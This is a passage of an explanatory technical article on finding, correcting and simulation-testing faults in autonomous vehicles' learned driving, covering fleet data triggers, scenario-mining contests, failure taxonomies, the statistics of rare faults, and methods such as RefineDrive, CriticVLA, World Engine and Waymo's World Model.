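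A prediction error is also different from a driving error. This method won't flag a driver that correctly predicts a near miss and carries on regardless, because the driver isn't surprised. It may flag a driver that did nothing wrong, since the pedestrian behind the van would surprise even an excellent driver.

*ReMAV* (Sharif and Marijan, 2023) looks for uncertainty instead of surprise. It records a driver in simulation and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain the driver's actions. It then uses that reward to find moments when the driver seems unsure, even though its driving looks normal. Adding small disturbances at those moments increased collisions with vehicles by 35% and with pedestrians by 48%. The test covered three simulated scenarios, so it is weak evidence about real logs, but it suggests that uneventful driving can contain weaknesses that no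 trigger or rule would find.

### Comparing the car with another plan

A car can wait too long at an empty junction without surprising anyone or breaking a rule. To find this kind of fault, software can give the recorded scene to a second planner and compare its plan with what the car did. If the car waited 12 seconds and the second planner would have left safely after 3, the software should flag the clip. It should compare the quality of the two plans rather than their paths, because two good plans can follow quite different paths.

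Tesla has used a version of this in which a person provides one of the plans. According to Touretzky's (2022) *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, the Autopilot software keeps planning what it would do while a person drives, and the car records cases where the person does something else as possible training data. Dynamically Typed describes a related loop from 2021, in which Tesla ran new perception models silently in its cars, turned their wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the training data and retrained. Tesla ran this loop seven times for the first release of its camera-only system and ended up with a million 10-second videos.

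A disagreement does not show which side was wrong, and Tesla's customers presumably make plenty of mistakes too. In a driverless fleet, both plans have to come from software. The second planner could be larger and slower than the one in the car, but if both learned from the same data, they may produce the same bad plan. The comparison is also an open-loop test, so a plan to pull out earlier may look safe only because no driver in the recording had to brake for it.

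### Searching for a described situation

Engineers who already suspect a weakness can search for situations that would reveal it. A Tesla patent filed in 2019, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), describes how a fleet can do this while it drives. Engineers train a small classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of, say, tunnel exits. The classifier runs in the car and takes its input from an inner layer of the network that already processes the camera images. It scores how likely each image is to show a tunnel exit, and the car uploads images that score above a threshold. Engineers can add conditions, such as a recent disengagement of an automated driving feature or a limit of one upload every 30 minutes.

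These classifiers need little computing power because they reuse the main network's work, and engineers can send out a new one without changing the driving software. A patent describes what a company wants to protect, which may differ from what it uses, but Tesla did collect data in a similar way. Dynamically Typed counts 221 hand-written triggers in Tesla's fleet in 2021, and *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports that fleet collection gave the company tens of thousands of new examples for its stop-sign detector. The news site Inverse reports that Tesla could collect and automatically label 10,000 clips in a week.

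Cars that upload only what a trigger selects leave no central record of the rest of their driving, so an engineer who later thinks of a new kind of fault can search for it only in future driving.

Engineers can search a company's stored logs with ordinary sentences. The Argoverse 2 Scenario Mining Challenge, a public contest, tests how well this works. It uses 10,000 written descriptions and 1,000 recordings of about 15 seconds each, a total of 4.2 hours. A system must decide whether a recording matches a description, when the described event starts and ends, and which road users take part.

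The contest's baseline system, RefAV, does this with a language model that writes short programs, as Chen and Greer (2026) explain in *SMc2f*. The model receives the description and a list of 28 small functions, such as one that checks whether a vehicle is turning and another that finds objects in front of it. It combines these functions into a program that runs on the recorded tracks of all road users. Engineers can read the program to see why it selected a clip. But the model sometimes writes code that crashes or mixes up which vehicle is in front of which. The program also does not use the camera images, so any errors in the tracks carry over into its results.

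The third-placed entry in 2026, *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), took four steps to reduce these errors. It started with a language model that wrote one program per description and scored 22.1 out of 100 on the contest's main measure, which rewards a system for finding the right road users and following them throughout the event. Repairing broken tracks raised the score to 24.0. More robust functions, including some that query a vision-language model about the images, raised it to 31.5. The system then ran each program on real logs, summarised what it found and let the language model correct its code, which raised the score to 34.0. Typical mistakes were limits so strict that nothing matched and relations that pointed the wrong way. Finally, rewording the descriptions raised the score to 35.0. The rewording had to keep the meaning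 intact, for example by not replacing "passing" with "overtaking" or "stopped" with "parked".

AutoMine scored 36.4 on the contest's test recordings, and the winner scored 38.5. AutoMine came first on an easier measure, which is based only on whether a matching road user is present at each moment. Its balanced accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching moments it recognises and the share of other moments it correctly rejects. The contest helps entrants by using, for each description, whichever of ten confidence thresholds gives the best score on the main measure. Engineers searching a fleet log can't choose thresholds this way because they don't know the right answers in advance.

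Other systems search the images directly. One common method uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, so that software can find the images closest to a sentence. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Semantic-Drive*, points out that this often fails to distinguish a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the lane. His system first runs an object detector at a very low threshold, so that it lists even doubtful objects, such as a possible traffic cone. Several vision-language models then check the list against the images and describe the scene, and another model merges their reports. If the reports conflict over a serious hazard, that model favours the one that found it, provided that the reasoning holds up. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, the system found 96.6% of the relevant scenes, while CLIP found 47.5%. Favouring reports of hazards should produce high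 recall, so the system's precision matters just as much. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super can also answer questions about a scene.

All these searches depend on someone thinking of the right description. They also find only situations, so a critic still has to judge how the car handled them.

### Sorting flags into types

A thousand flags may come from a thousand separate mistakes or from one mistake the driver keeps repeating. Engineers need to know which, because they can retrain the driver far more easily on a recurring mistake than on many unrelated ones.

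Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal automated the sorting in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025). Their method starts from recordings of known failures, each marked with the time of failure. Software selects frames from before and after that time and drops near-duplicates. A vision-language model then writes an explanation of what went wrong, and a language model groups the explanations into named types. It repeats the grouping several times with differently worded instructions, merges the results, and assigns each recording to a type. Recordings that fit no type become outliers, which may be the first examples of a new fault.

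The researchers tested the explanations on a household robot's failures, whose causes experts had already written down. The explanations matched the experts' causes for 76% of 100 simulated recordings and 57% of 30 real ones, as judged by a language model. In the simulated set, the method's failure types covered all eight that the experts had defined. The list of types can therefore be right even when many individual explanations are wrong, and it is probably more reliable than the label on any single clip.

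For driving, the researchers used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. They used videos of human drivers because no public collection of driverless failures was available. The method produced failure types such as rear-end collisions and unsafe cut-ins, which closely matched the US Department of Transportation's list for crash research. The researchers judged the match by eye and had no expert labels to check the individual videos against.

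The best evidence that sorting failures helps comes from a robot in a simulated office, whose failures included collisions with featureless walls and thin objects. Gupta and colleagues gathered 40,000 extra training samples near such walls and objects, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the office reduced it only to 34%. It is unclear whether driving would improve as much, and the method can only sort failures that something else has already found.

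### When faults are rare

Flawed driving is so rare that even an accurate critic is wrong about most of the clips it flags. A fleet of Waymo's size drives about 200,000 hours a week, by the earlier estimate, which makes 40 million 18-second clips. Suppose that 400 of those clips contain a real fault, or one fault per 10,000 miles, and that the critic catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clips without one.

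Real flags: 400 × 0.95 = 380

False flags: 39,999,600 × 0.001 ≈ 40,000

Precision: 380 / 40,380 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the flags are false, even though the critic classifies 99.9% of all clips correctly. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one clip in 100,000 for half of the flags to be real. The detectors above all have much higher rates. The costly-surprise detector, with its 8.4% false-alarm rate, would produce about 3.4 million false flags from the same week.

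Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. If people review each one for a minute, the work takes about 670 hours, or 17 people working full time, far fewer than the 5,000 needed to watch everything. But if the flags go straight into retraining, more than 99% of the supposed corrections would apply to driving that wasn't flawed.

A second, slower check can remove false flags. If it rejects 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the real ones, 361 real flags and 400 false ones remain, so precision rises to 47% while recall falls to 90%. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. For example, if both models mistake steam from a manhole for an obstacle, both will wrongly flag the car for not braking.

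Precision also depends on what counts as a fault. If the company counts every needless hesitation as a fault, and there are then 4,000 real faults, the same critic has a precision of almost 9%. A company could therefore raise the critic's precision by broadening the definition, without changing the critic.

### Estimating what the critic missed

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people can review a sample of the flags. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed faults are scattered among the clips nobody reviewed.

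In the example above, the critic missed 20 faults among nearly 40 million unflagged clips. If the company reviews 100,000 of these at random, which takes 500 hours at normal speed, it should expect to find

100,000 × 20 / 40,000,000 = 0.05 missed faults

The audit has about a 95% chance of finding nothing, and that result would prove very little. By a standard statistical rule, finding no faults in 100,000 clips is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the critic would have missed 1,200 faults across the whole week, and its recall would be 24% instead of 95%. If its recall is 95%, the company would have to review 6 million clips to expect to find three missed faults.

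An audit can find more misses by concentrating on clips that the critic almost flagged. If half of the 20 misses are among the million clips just below the threshold, reviewing 100,000 of those should turn up one. But this doesn't measure how many faults the critic confidently scored as good driving, and those are more worrying.

Another approach borrows a method that biologists use to count animals, called capture-recapture. It needs two sources that find faults separately, such as a critic and reports from riders. Suppose the critic finds 300 real faults, riders report 80, and 60 appear on both lists. The critic found 60 of the riders' 80, or 75%. If it is equally good at finding all the other faults, its 300 are 75% of the total, which gives

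300 × 80 / 60 = 400 faults in all

The estimate assumes that the critic finds the faults riders report no more easily than other faults. That is unlikely, since riders and the critic both tend to notice conspicuous faults such as sudden braking. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous faults and 700 subtle ones, such as passing a cyclist a little too closely. The critic finds 90% of the conspicuous faults and 30% of the subtle ones, for a total of 90 + 210 = 300. Riders report 60 conspicuous faults and 20 subtle ones, for a total of 80. The expected overlap is 90% of 60 plus 30% of 20, or 54 + 6 = 60.

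These are the same numbers that led to the estimate of 400, but the real total is 800, so the critic's recall is 37.5% instead of 75%. The company could reduce the error by making separate estimates for conspicuous and quiet faults, but the estimate for quiet faults would be very uncertain because only six of them are on both lists. The method can also underestimate the critic's recall if riders mostly report discomfort while the critic mostly finds traffic violations, because the lists then overlap less. A fault that neither riders nor the critic can recognise, such as a breach of a local traffic rule that the critic never learned, will not appear on either list, however many weeks of driving the company collects.

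## Producing better behaviour from a flagged event

In the freeway example, a flag on the car's hard braking doesn't show whether it would have been best to slow earlier, change lanes or leave a longer gap from the start. Someone has to choose a better plan, and the driver has to learn it without getting worse at ordinary driving. The methods and numbers in this section come from published research, including one test on a Huawei car, rather than from Waymo.

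### Where the better plan comes from

The obvious source of better behaviour is a person, because when a safety driver takes over, the log records what the car was doing and what the person did instead. But *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which trains driving models on takeovers, warns that learning only from what follows a takeover leaves thin safety margins. On the freeway, a person would probably take over once the other vehicle was already in the way. The recording would show a good emergency stop, but the model needs to learn to slow down before there is an emergency. The paper's method, TakeVLA, therefore also trains on the period before the takeover, with guidance in words. The operator of a driverless fleet would have to collect such corrections in test cars or ask people to draw better paths afterwards.

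A computer planner can also find a better path, especially if it has information the car lacked. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates alternative plans for NAVSIM scenes using lane centrelines, maps of the drivable area and the future positions of obstacles. It tries different speeds and positions in the road, including plans that brake on approach or stop and start again. It discards plans that leave the road or hit something, scores the rest with the benchmark's rules and keeps a varied set of good ones.

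As in DrivoR, CLOVER then has the driver propose 64 paths and a learned scorer rank them. Training pulls the driver's proposals towards the top-ranked paths. It also pulls them towards any path that no other path matches or beats on every sub-score, so that a slow, very safe plan can survive alongside a faster one. According to Ang and colleagues, the scorer can make mistakes as long as the paths it selects are, on average, truly better than the driver's usual proposals. They keep each update small because a driver can learn to exploit the scorer's errors. This kind of search also can't find a plan the driver never proposes, so ranking won't help if none of the 64 paths slows early for the cut-in.

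Given a description of the event, a language model can name the fault and suggest a change, such as slowing down because the vehicle alongside is drifting over. Engineers can read its reasoning, but Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *RefineDrive* that free-form explanations are hard to verify and may blame the wrong object. Their worry is reasonable, because a model's explanations were often wrong in the robot test by Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal.

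### How the driver learns from it

Suppose that in situation s the car followed plan a⁻, which the critic flagged, and that a⁺ is the better plan. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the driver chooses plan a in that situation. The simplest way to teach a⁺ is imitation, which adjusts the driver to minimise

−log π(a⁺ | s)

This loss is 2.3 if the driver gives the better plan a 10% chance, and 0.7 if it gives the plan a 50% chance. Companies already train drivers this way on human driving, so they can add corrections to the existing data. However, imitation does not directly use the flagged plan.

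Training on preference pairs uses both plans. A common version, direct preference optimization, comes from work on language models and minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( π(a⁺ | s) / π₀(a⁺ | s) ) − log( π(a⁻ | s) / π₀(a⁻ | s) ) ] )

π₀ is the driver before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the old driver. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better plan and halves that of the flagged one, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on the gap between the two plans, so it can fall even when both become less likely, provided the flagged plan's probability falls by a larger factor. *Learning from Mistakes* lists several methods that use preferences to learn from takeovers, and criticises them for fitting the demonstrated actions without exploring others.

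Reinforcement learning does explore. The driver practises on simulated variations of the event, and training maximises the average over many rollouts of

R(τ) − λ · Σₜ KL( π(· | oₜ) ‖ π₀(· | oₜ) )

where τ is a rollout, R(τ) its total reward and oₜ what the driver observes at time t. KL measures how far the new driver's choices have moved from the old driver's, and λ sets the penalty for moving. This is the objective in *World Engine* (2026), a system that trains on simulated versions of its driver's failures. Nobody has to supply a⁺, but the engineers need a simulator and a reward that recognises good driving.

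In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) at Waymo and UCLA used imitation followed by reinforcement learning to train simulated road users rather than the car's own driver. They reasoned that collisions are so rare in human driving that imitation does little to discourage them. Their reward subtracted a penalty for each collision and another for straying from the recorded path, which kept the simulated traffic realistic.

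### Learning from the driver's own failed plans

RefineDrive combines imitation of corrected plans with reinforcement learning. It starts with a driver trained to copy human paths in NAVSIM's training scenes. The driver is built on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that handles images and text. The researchers then run the driver on the same scenes, and NAVSIM's simulator carries out each plan. A plan counts as a failure if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. This step resembles the critic's search of a fleet log, except that it uses fixed rules instead of a learned critic and doesn't count slow or uncomfortable driving as a failure.

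Software then writes a diagnosis from the simulator's records. For a collision, it gives the time, the type of object, its position relative to the car and its location in the front camera image. For a plan that leaves the road, it gives the time and the side. The language model doesn't determine the cause, so the diagnosis can't contradict the simulation.

Next the software looks for the smallest change that makes the plan safe. It has a bank of human paths from the training scenes, grouped by shape. Starting with the group that the failed plan belongs to, it tests the paths in order of their distance from that plan:

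d(τ, τ⁻) = ‖ φ(τ) − φ(τ⁻) ‖

where τ⁻ is the failed plan and φ(τ) lists a path's positions and headings on a common scale. Each path comes from a different scene or a different moment, so the simulator has to check it in the scene where the driver failed. The search accepts the first path that has no at-fault collision, stays on drivable ground and never comes close to a collision. If the driver clipped a parked car while passing it, the correction will probably pass a little wider. The human in that scene may have waited behind the car instead, and copying that would change much more than the fault.

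The driver then trains on 32,650 examples. In each one, it receives the scene and its failed plan, and learns to write the diagnosis followed by the corrected path. It makes these corrections only in training. On the road, it would plan in a single pass from the scene alone.

Reinforcement learning comes last and, as with DriveCritic, compares several attempts at the same scene. The reward for a plan is

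R = 2F + (1 − F/2) · S + F · P/4

F is 1 if the plan passes all three safety checks and 0 otherwise. S is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the plan stays farther from obstacles and road edges and when any violation occurs later. P is progress. An unsafe plan gets at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so no amount of progress can make up for a failed check. PDMS is less strict, and gives 7/12 both to a smooth plan that makes full progress but comes close to a collision and to a smooth, safe plan that makes no progress.

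The scores below are out of 100, and all come from scenes kept out of training.

| Training after the first imitation stage | No at-fault collision | On drivable ground | No imminent collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
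| Corrections, then PDMS as the reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| The human's paths as corrections, then reinforcement learning | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| RefineDrive (nearest safe paths, then reinforcement learning) | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Reinforcement learning alone produces 3.5 of the 4-point gain in PDMS, but makes collisions more common. Training on corrections first adds the other half point, and mainly helps by bringing the collision score back up. RefineDrive is hardly better than the original driver at avoiding collisions, at 98.7 against 98.6. It gains mostly by staying on the road and making more progress.

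The nearest safe path also works slightly better as a correction than the human's path. Before reinforcement learning, it gives a PDMS of 88.6 instead of 88.2, although the retrieved paths score slightly lower on average than the human ones, 95.4 against 95.8. A smaller change may be easier to learn. Leaving out the written diagnosis lowers PDMS to 88.3 at that stage and to 91.3 at the end of training. The differences are small, and Sun and colleagues give one figure per variant with no spread across repeated training runs, so some could be chance.

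RefineDrive gets 89.4 on the extended score, just behind a driver called DriveFine at 89.7. It is weaker on lane keeping, at 94.4 against 97.7, and on driving in the right direction, at 98.1 against 99.5. RefineDrive uses neither check in its corrections or its reward. All these results come from four-second plans in NAVSIM, and RefineDrive has not driven a real car.

### Using a language model to find the fault

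*Judge, Then Drive*, a Bosch Research paper by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), presents CriticVLA, which uses one model to plan a path and correct it while driving. The model first produces a rough path. It then lists six possible risks, such as a collision or a missed stop sign, and marks each true or false. It recommends a change of speed or direction and produces a refined path.

They trained it on 12.9 million paths from CARLA, an open driving simulator. About 2 million were the model's own rough plans. They made the rest by altering good paths, for example by changing the speed, shifting the car sideways or steering it into something. Software labelled the faults by comparing each path with the expert's and checking it for collisions and broken traffic rules. The critique is in words, but the labels used to train it came from geometry and rules, as they did for RefineDrive's diagnoses.

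On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, the rough plans alone completed 70.6% of the routes. Refining them without a written critique raised this to 71.1%, and adding the critique raised it to 72.3%. Also training on the disturbed paths raised it to 73.3%. The total gain of 2.7 points is about six routes, and the result for the rough plans varied by about 1.5 points between runs.

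The benefit is larger on a set of 44 difficult routes, where one round of refinement raised the number completed from 27 to 32. A second round added one more, and a third lost two. Yang and colleagues explain that the critic is reliable only for plans similar to those it trained on, and that no training set covers every plan that repeated refinement can produce. Refinement also needs a decent starting plan. When they added large random errors to the rough plans, success on the difficult routes fell from 72.7% to 62.8%. They tested CriticVLA only in simulation.

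*From Failures to Fixes* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes SERA, a "scenario repair" method that uses a language model to choose training scenes rather than paths. A driving model attempts a set of routes in the CARLA simulator, and software records its faults in plain text, such as running a red light at certain coordinates. The language model summarises these faults as patterns, such as late braking near intersections. It then picks scenes with similar descriptions from a bank of 1,000 recorded clips, checks which faults its choices have missed and revises the list. The driving model trains briefly by imitating the driving in the chosen clips. Because the clips show good driving in similar scenes, nobody has to work out what the model should have done in the scene where it failed.

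The gains were small. The driving model UniAD went from completing 8.1% of the 220 routes to 9.6%, or about three more routes, and another model, TCP, went from 22.3% to 23.9%. Training UniAD on randomly chosen clips instead lowered its success rate from the original 8.1% to 6.9%, and training it on the language model's first choices lowered it to 7.5%. TCP showed the same pattern. A few extra examples can therefore make a model worse if they are badly chosen. This work, too, took place only in simulation.

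### Practising on variations of a failure

*World Engine* builds simulated worlds from the scenes in which its driver failed. The researchers trained a driver on about half of NAVSIM's training scenes, then tested it on the same scenes and found 5,340, roughly one in ten, in which its plan hit something or left the road. Software reconstructed each scene from the recording as a large collection of small coloured blobs (3D Gaussian splatting), and can then render the view from positions the real car never reached. Another model generated new behaviour for the surrounding traffic, such as a sharper cut-in, so one failure can become hundreds of variations.

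The driver practised on these by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. The researchers compared several kinds of practice on 288 difficult test scenes, each four seconds long. The car passes a scene if it hits nothing and stays on the road.

| Extra training | Difficult scenes passed | Progress there | Closed-loop PDMS there | Open-loop PDMS in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
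| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 | 85.6 |
| Logs of ordinary driving | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 | 87.7 |
| Logs of the failed scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 | 88.5 |
| Synthetic scenes with replayed behaviour | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 | 82.6 |
| Closed-loop rollouts | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 | 88.5 |
| Closed-loop rollouts with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 | 89.0 |

The full method passed 256 scenes, compared with 212 for the original driver. Training on the failed recordings themselves didn't increase the number of scenes passed, even though open-loop scores on difficult scenes rose from 47.1 to 59.2. The synthetic replays raised the pass rate almost as much as the full method, but the car drove worse in ordinary scenes and made far less progress, which matters because a car can pass many four-second tests by creeping forward.

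*World Engine* is also the only one of these four methods with results from driving on real roads. Huawei trained a driving model on 80,000 hours of recordings, then trained it further on a million generated clips mixed with five million ordinary ones. In Huawei's own simulator, collisions fell by 45.5% across 643 difficult cut-ins and by 24.1% at difficult intersections. In nearly 11,000 ordinary cases, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%.

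A car with the new driver then covered about 200 km in Shanghai without an intervention, while the old driver needed one, when another car cut in. One intervention is too few to compare the two. By the statistical rule used earlier for audits, no interventions in 200 km is compatible with a rate of up to about one every 67 km. The road test shows the new driver can operate a real car, but the evidence that it is safer comes almost entirely from simulation.

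The published results cover a single round of this training. When the researchers repeated the cycle with their small model, its driving tended to become unstable, perhaps because the model was too small to learn new corrections without disturbing old ones. They don't know whether larger models avoid this. This matters for a fleet because its loop is supposed to run again with every batch of logs. In *World Modeling for Physical AI*, kashyap7x also raises a practical objection, estimating that the simulation takes millions of GPU hours to make relatively small adjustments to the driver.

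### How corrections go wrong

A driver can learn to handle one clip without learning what caused the fault. After training on the freeway event, it might brake early for a white van beside that exit sign and still react late to a lorry elsewhere. Changing the traffic helps, but *World Engine*'s variations all use the recorded stretch of road. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes testing the driver again on constructed scenarios after every round of training, and using the remaining failures to decide what to generate next. These tests may reveal if the driver has learned only the original clip.

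Some corrections are possible only in hindsight. CLOVER's planner is given the future position of every obstacle, so it can slow down in time for the pedestrian behind the parked van. A driver that copies this plan may learn to brake hard for every parked van. CLOVER limits the harm by adding such plans to the driver's options, alongside the human's path, and leaving the choice to a scorer that works without that information. RefineDrive discards a collision if its software can't reliably locate the object in the current camera image. This filter is meant to keep the diagnosis tied to something visible to the driver, but it should also remove most collisions with hidden pedestrians. It doesn't remove collisions with a visible pedestrian who steps out without warning.

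Practising on many variations deals with this more directly. If the pedestrian steps out in a few of them, the driver earns the most reward by choosing a speed that works well on average. But the average depends on how often the simulator makes the pedestrian step out, and a system that deliberately generates danger will make this happen more often than it does on real roads. That may be one reason progress fell from 56.7 to 47.7 when *World Engine* added generated traffic.

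Training on rare events can also make the driver forget ordinary driving. To guard against this, *World Engine* includes the KL penalty in its objective and mixes in real logs. CLOVER penalises proposals that move away from those of an earlier copy of the driver, and RefineDrive looks for corrections close to the original plan. CriticVLA's basic training mix includes 15% undisturbed paths, so that the critic also learns when to leave a plan alone. These measures reduce the risk, but the synthetic replays show that engineers still have to test for lost skills.

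The last problem is a shortage of examples. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) suggests that a few can be enough if they target the driver's own weaknesses. Its method creates 50 dangerous scenes for a particular driver and gives a safe way out of each as the correct answer. After two drivers each trained on their own scenes, the first one's collision rate in simulation fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and the second one's from 37.5% to 19.2%, while ordinary driving largely held up. When the second driver trained on the first one's scenes instead, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 points, compared with 18.3 points using its own. A company that replaces its driver may therefore find its old corrections less useful.

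Other developers generate the missing examples with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will continue. *X-World* (2026) describes using one to train a driver on cases it handles badly, such as people emerging from hidden spots at intersections. But *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) finds that such models tend to give dangerous scenes a safe ending, because the people who recorded the training data usually avoided the accident. In such a simulator, when a driver brakes too late, the pedestrian may step back or the other car may swerve, and the driver may earn a good reward despite its mistake. The paper proposes a model trained to predict safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either, and tests it on real sensor data from staged pedestrian crossings.

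## Testing the corrected driver in simulation

The candidate fix for the freeway event is a driver that should brake a second earlier when another vehicle cuts across three lanes. To test it, engineers use the log to recreate the road and traffic in simulation. They put the car where it was a few seconds before the cut-in and let the new driver take over. It makes sense to run the old driver first. If it doesn't brake late and hard, as it did on the road, the simulation doesn't reproduce whatever caused the fault, and a good result from the new driver is little evidence that the fix works.

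### When other cars follow the recording

The simulation that needs the least computation replays the recorded movements of all other road users. As the freeway example showed, the van behind may then hit a car that brakes earlier. Suppose the car and the van were travelling at 25 metres a second, 35 metres apart, and braked to a stop in the same way, the van one second after the car. The gap shrinks by 25 metres during that delay, so the van stops 10 metres behind the car. If the new driver brakes a second earlier, the recorded van brakes two seconds after it. The van now needs a gap of 50 metres but has only 35, so the improvement causes a crash in the simulation. Peng and colleagues give the same example of a false collision.

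Some benchmarks deal with this by counting only collisions that are the car's fault. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, describes such a test in a simulator called AlpaSim. The simulator renders new camera images from wherever the car goes, but the other road users still repeat their recorded movements. A run scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres sideways from its route. Otherwise, the score is the distance covered divided by 80% of the recorded distance, capped at 1.

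Scoring a driver only on the incidents it caused can miss bad driving. For example, a driver that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind would normally not be blamed. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driver trained with reinforcement learning got an AlpaSim score of 0.37 when only its own faults counted and 0.16 when every incident counted. The training cut the share of runs that left the road from 24% to 12%, but it also made the driving more conservative. The paper warns against interpreting the score on its own.

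*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that benchmarks differ in how far they close the loop. NAVSIM's second version partly closes it, using scenes prepared in advance. According to Ang and colleagues, it scores the driver's first four-second plan, then tests the driver in follow-up scenes that start from various places where a plan could have left the car. The scenes that start closest to where the driver's plan ended count most. The benchmark multiplies the two scores, so 0.9 on the first plan and 0.8 on the follow-ups gives 0.72.

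### Road users that react

Even a simple rule, such as braking one second after the vehicle in front does, makes the van in the example behave better. It then stops 10 metres behind the car, whichever driver is in control. But the rule doesn't reproduce how human drivers hesitate, change their minds or look at their phones.

Learned traffic models get closer to human behaviour. In Peng and colleagues' model, each road user picks an acceleration from a grid of 169 options at every time step, based on what everyone did in the previous steps. If the car slows, the van can respond at the next step.

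Peng and colleagues' penalty for collisions makes simulated traffic more realistic when the untrained model crashes too often, but simulated drivers can also become too good at avoiding crashes. Suppose one real van driver in 1,000 would fail to react to a sudden stop. If simulated van drivers always react, needless braking will look harmless in simulation even though it could cause a crash on a real road.

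### Rebuilding the sensor data

If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, its cameras are in different positions, so the recorded images no longer match what they would capture. Engineers can skip the images and give the driver's planning software the positions of all objects, but this leaves perception untested. To test the whole driver, they have to produce the images it would have received.

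One way to test the corrected driver in simulation is to reconstruct the scene from the recording, as *World Engine* did with coloured blobs. Because each blob is stored separately, engineers can move or remove the ones that make up a car. *Real2Sim* (2026) adds simulated physics so that objects can also interact. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a drive that a research car recorded on a public urban road. It then compares how a model that steers from camera images behaves on the real road, in the plain CARLA simulator, and in CARLA with reconstructed images.

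Reconstructed images have to make the driver behave as real ones would, even if a person could tell them apart. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tests this by giving the driving model UniAD either real or reconstructed images of the same driving. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 metres with real images, 0.82 metres with DecoupleGS's images, and 0.94 to 1.15 metres with images from three other simulators. This is encouraging, but two sets of plans can have the same average error and go wrong in different scenes. The test was also open-loop, so it didn't check the images a car would receive after leaving its recorded path.

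Waymo argues that reconstruction fails here because the recording doesn't show places the cameras never faced. A generative model can fill in the missing parts, but they may look right and still be wrong. For example, the model may show an empty lane where the real one had a motorcycle.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. In the announcement, Waymo doesn't explain how basing the simulator on Genie 3 fits with its December account, in which the simulator and the driver share a foundation model.

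Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- Driving actions decide where the car goes. The simulator can follow the recorded route or show what would have happened on another one.
- The scene layout sets the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. An engineer could make the freeway cut-in sharper or add a second car.
- Written instructions change the weather or time of day, or create a whole scene from nothing.

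Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the car's cameras and lidar would record. Waymo says these simulations are the most realistic because they come from real footage. But a dashcam records only one view and no lidar, so the model still has to make up most of the sensor data. A more efficient version can simulate longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow street.

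The announcement included many videos but no benchmark results or other measurements of realism. The rarest scenes are also the hardest to check. A company can compare a simulated lane change with thousands of recorded ones, but it probably has no lidar recording of a tornado to compare with a simulated one.

### Varying the event

A fix that works in one version of the cut-in may fail when the other vehicle is slightly closer, so engineers can vary the event. Combining five speeds, five gaps, five starting moments and four kinds of weather gives 500 rollouts for each driver.

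Some of these will be impossible to pass by braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second and the other vehicle enters its lane at a steady 20. If the car reacts in half a second and then slows by 8 metres per second every second, the gap shrinks before their speeds match by

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 8) = 11.25 metres

The car avoids a crash if a vehicle cuts in 14 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 10 metres ahead. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 5 metres per second each second, the gap shrinks by 15 metres, so the 14-metre cut-in also ends in a crash. A simulator that changes the weather therefore has to change the tyres' grip as well as the images. Waymo's announcement shows images of different weather but doesn't mention grip.

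To estimate a driver's crash risk from its test results, engineers have to know how often each variation happens on the road. A driver that fails 10 of the 500 variations has failed 2% of the tests, but those 10 might represent one in 50 real cut-ins or one in a million.

### Comparing simulated traffic with recorded traffic

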